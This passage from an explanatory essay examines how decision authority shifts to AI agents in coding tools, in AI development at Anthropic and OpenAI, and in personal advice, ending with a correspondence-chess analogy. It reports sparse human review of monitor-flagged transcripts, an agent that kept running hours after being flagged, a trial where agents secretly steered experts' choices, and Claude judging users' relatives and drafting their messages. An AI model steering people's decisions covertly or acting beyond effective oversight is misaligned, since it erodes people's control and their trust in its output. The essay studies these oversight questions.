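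In one respect, the change reduced the agent's power, because auto mode sets aside the broadest of the users' own rules, and commands they had approved in advance are now checked. Much of the authority has moved to Anthropic, which defines what counts as dangerous, just as the maker of the heating controller defined how much a unit of gas should count. Organisations can add their own prohibitions. Any user can switch modes with a keystroke, but those who never change the setting accept Anthropic's judgement of which actions need human approval.

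Anthropic had commercial reasons too. It reports that business users in auto mode submit about 25% more proposed code changes, though teams that adopted it early may have been more productive anyway. The company still advises people to review risky changes to live systems themselves, but users in auto mode get less practice at reviewing.

### Agents that build AI

AI companies use their own agents to develop their next models, and who decides has wider consequences there. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026), a report by the safety organisation Apollo Research, describes a gradual delegation of this work to agents, which would be complete when no human took part. The report divides this delegation into execution, review of the agents' work, and decision-making, which covers setting research direction and authorising major steps such as a release.

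Execution is the part of the work that has shifted furthest to AI agents. Claude writes more than 90% of the code that goes into Anthropic's systems, and about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering there at any one time in August 2026. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, agents working interactively with staff put in six hours for every hour employees worked.

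The most quoted figure comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which estimates that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. In this measure, an agent leads when it completes most of a task from a broad request, while people supervise, correct its course and approve the result. In more than 90% of the work, agents at least did large pieces under close direction. Anthropic did not report that Claude was fully autonomous in any kind of work it measured.

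A person who makes a broad request and approves the result may still set the goal and the standard for success. In Ru's terms, the 26% measures who performs the steps, and the staff could still be governing. In their summary, Pistillo and colleagues infer from this figure that high-level decisions such as safety assessments and releases are increasingly passing to agents. The definition doesn't support that inference, and they later say that people still set the broader direction and control the major decisions.

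Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides model development into research and engineering, which includes writing the code and overseeing the training. Pistillo and colleagues quote its account of a project in which agents designed every experiment and setting the direction was "the only meaningful role a human played". How much this left to the human depends on how specific the direction was. An instruction such as "Find out why the model gives up on long tasks" leaves almost all of the framing to the agents, while a request to test one stated explanation leaves them far less.

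### How much people check

People now review very little of what the agents do. Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people review about 50. The company doesn't publish the total number of transcripts, but it says the monitors flag one or two in every thousand. Pistillo and colleagues infer from this that there are 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, so people review between one in a million and one in two million. They also infer from OpenAI's own report that between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 of its internal coding agents' sessions went to a person.

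These figures cover dedicated safety review, and Anthropic's cover only its most-used internal platform. The estimate leaves out other kinds of review, such as an engineer reading an agent's code before using it. Pistillo and colleagues' summary is therefore too broad when it states that people review less than 0.01% of agent activity. The true share is higher, but nobody outside the companies knows by how much.

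People can't closely follow everything their agents do. Wilmers and colleagues found that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read all their agents' output. Employees were instead building tools to keep track of the agents, which puts another layer of software between them and the work. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human code review had already become the bottleneck, as we would expect from the argument from competition. Pistillo and colleagues add that Claude sessions at Anthropic spend around 80% of their time waiting for a person. They also quote Anthropic's acknowledgement, in a company document, that teams "may accept code changes they don't fully understand".

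The 50 transcripts that people read come from those the monitors flagged, after more automatic filtering and with summaries written by AI, so a fault that the monitors don't recognise is unlikely to reach a reviewer. A random sample of 50 would be a reasonable way to look for common problems, since a fault found in 5% of all transcripts would have a 92% chance of appearing in it at least once. In terms of the five decisions, people still do some of the checking, but software frames what they check.

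Stopping an agent can also take much longer than noticing a problem. In an incident that OpenAI disclosed, its monitor flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began to look three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. The person had the right to stop the agent throughout, but because such a system acts many times a minute, the agent had most of the effective authority during that time.

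| Decision | Who holds it in AI development, by the companies' accounts |
|---|---|
| Setting the goal | Senior staff, who set the broad direction |
| Framing the options | Agents to a growing extent, since they propose and design experiments and summarise test results |
| Choosing | Staff for releases and other major steps, agents for many smaller ones |
| Carrying out | Agents, for most of the code |
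| Checking or stopping | Automated monitors for most activity, people for a small selection |

### Authorising a release

At Anthropic and OpenAI, people such as chief executives, chief scientists and members of safety committees still authorise the release of a model. They can refuse, and this formal right is very important. But their decision depends heavily on tests of the model, and agents now help to create those tests and to filter and summarise the results. A committee member who reads such a summary is in the same position as the analyst who approved a report on falling sales, except that the model under review may belong to the same family as the agents that prepared the summary.

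Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which human experts worked with AI agents. The researchers secretly assigned each expert's agent an option to favour, and the experts chose that option 86% of the time. The size of the agents' influence depends on how often the experts would have chosen the same option with a neutral agent. Committee members also have colleagues to argue with and more at stake, so they may be less easily swayed. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that a person's signature on a decision proves that the person made it.

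They propose to measure the difference by planting flawed proposals among those that agents submit for approval, and counting how many of the flawed ones people reject. Similarly, US airport screeners are shown images of fictitious weapons on their X-ray displays, and medical laboratories are given samples with known results. AI companies have paid outsiders to test their automated monitors in this way, but by November 2026 none had published such a test of the people behind the monitors. Anthropic was considering a rule that would always reserve some decisions for people, but had not said which ones.

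Outsiders can check only part of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most extensive attempt so far. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, analysed Anthropic's data over about 11 weeks and interviewed staff. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic had the right to redact confidential information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

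That assessment was also about speed, which is separate from who decides. A company's pace could double or stay the same whether or not people were still choosing every direction. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies track the extent of automation together with its effects on oversight, because tests of what models can do may not reflect actual work.

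### Personal decisions

Programmers usually come to an agent with a goal. People who ask a chatbot about a quarrel or an illness may still be working out what they want, so the chatbot can influence the first of the five decisions. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for this influence in 1.5 million conversations with Claude. Two of the authors had also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*, the paper about whole societies losing influence to AI.

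A model rated each conversation for three risks: that the user might come away with a distorted picture of reality, make value judgements that were not really their own, or act against their own values. Severe risk was rare, occurring in about one conversation in 1,300 for beliefs, one in 2,100 for value judgements and one in 6,000 for actions. The rates were much higher in conversations about relationships and ways of living. In some of these, Claude passed judgement on the character of a partner or relative it knew only from the user's account, or wrote an entire personal message that the user appeared to send word for word.

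Someone who sends such a message has full formal authority over it, because she could change every line and nobody else has the right to decide what she says to her sister. But if Claude called her sister manipulative, came up with the aim of confronting her and wrote the message, little of the decision was left to her except sending it.

At a rate of one in 1,300 conversations, a person who has three a day could expect one with a severe risk to her beliefs about every 14 months, if the risk were the same in every conversation. In reality the risk is very uneven, and somebody who only asks about spreadsheets may never have such a conversation.

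The risk ratings concern what a conversation might lead to, and the researchers mostly couldn't see what people did afterwards. The researchers found that riskier conversations had become more common over time, but couldn't tell whether the models, the users or the subjects discussed had caused the increase. Users also tended to rate riskier conversations more favourably. A company that trained its chatbot to earn high user ratings might therefore encourage such conversations unintentionally, and asking users whether they felt in control would be a poor way to detect them.

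### Choosing the moves in correspondence chess

None of these logs records what people would have chosen without the AI. The shop owner may have accepted "three days" because Claude suggested it, or she may have already had it in mind, and the transcript could be the same in both cases. A company could find out by asking a random sample of users to write down their preferred approach before seeing Claude's. Correspondence chess offers another way to answer part of this question.

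In correspondence chess, players have days to consider each move. The International Correspondence Chess Federation requires players to decide their own moves, but lets them consult chess programs, known as engines, first. The best engines are rated more than 400 points above the world champion. Under the standard rating formula, a player 400 points below an opponent can expect about 9% of the points. A player who overrules a good engine because she prefers her own idea is usually making a mistake.

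The player still chooses the opening, the engines, how long to run them and which lines to examine more deeply. She chooses between moves that the engine rates as equal, and she can offer or accept a draw. A strong player may also recognise a blocked position in which the engine's evaluation shows an advantage that can never become a win. These choices take skill, but most of them direct the analysis, and the engine's evaluation then largely determines the move. She has the most freedom when choosing among equally rated moves, where her choice is least likely to change the result.

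At the highest level, nearly all games end in draws, as one would expect if both sides had engines that rarely make a serious mistake. The results therefore don't show how much the human player's skill adds.

Anyone can replay a finished game and check what an engine would have played in each position. Suppose it would have made 38 of the player's 40 moves. She didn't necessarily defer to her engine 38 times, since she might have found many of those moves alone. The other two moves show where her judgement may have made a difference, and a longer analysis can estimate whether they were better than the engine's. Over 100 games, a researcher could get a fair idea of what the human contributes, provided the engine and its computing time were similar to those the player used.

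An AI company could try something similar by rerunning coding sessions without the user's corrections. The results would be harder to judge than in chess, which has a fixed goal, so an engine can calculate which move serves it better. Someone would have to ask the shop owner which version of the late-order program was better, and her answer might depend on what Claude had already told her.
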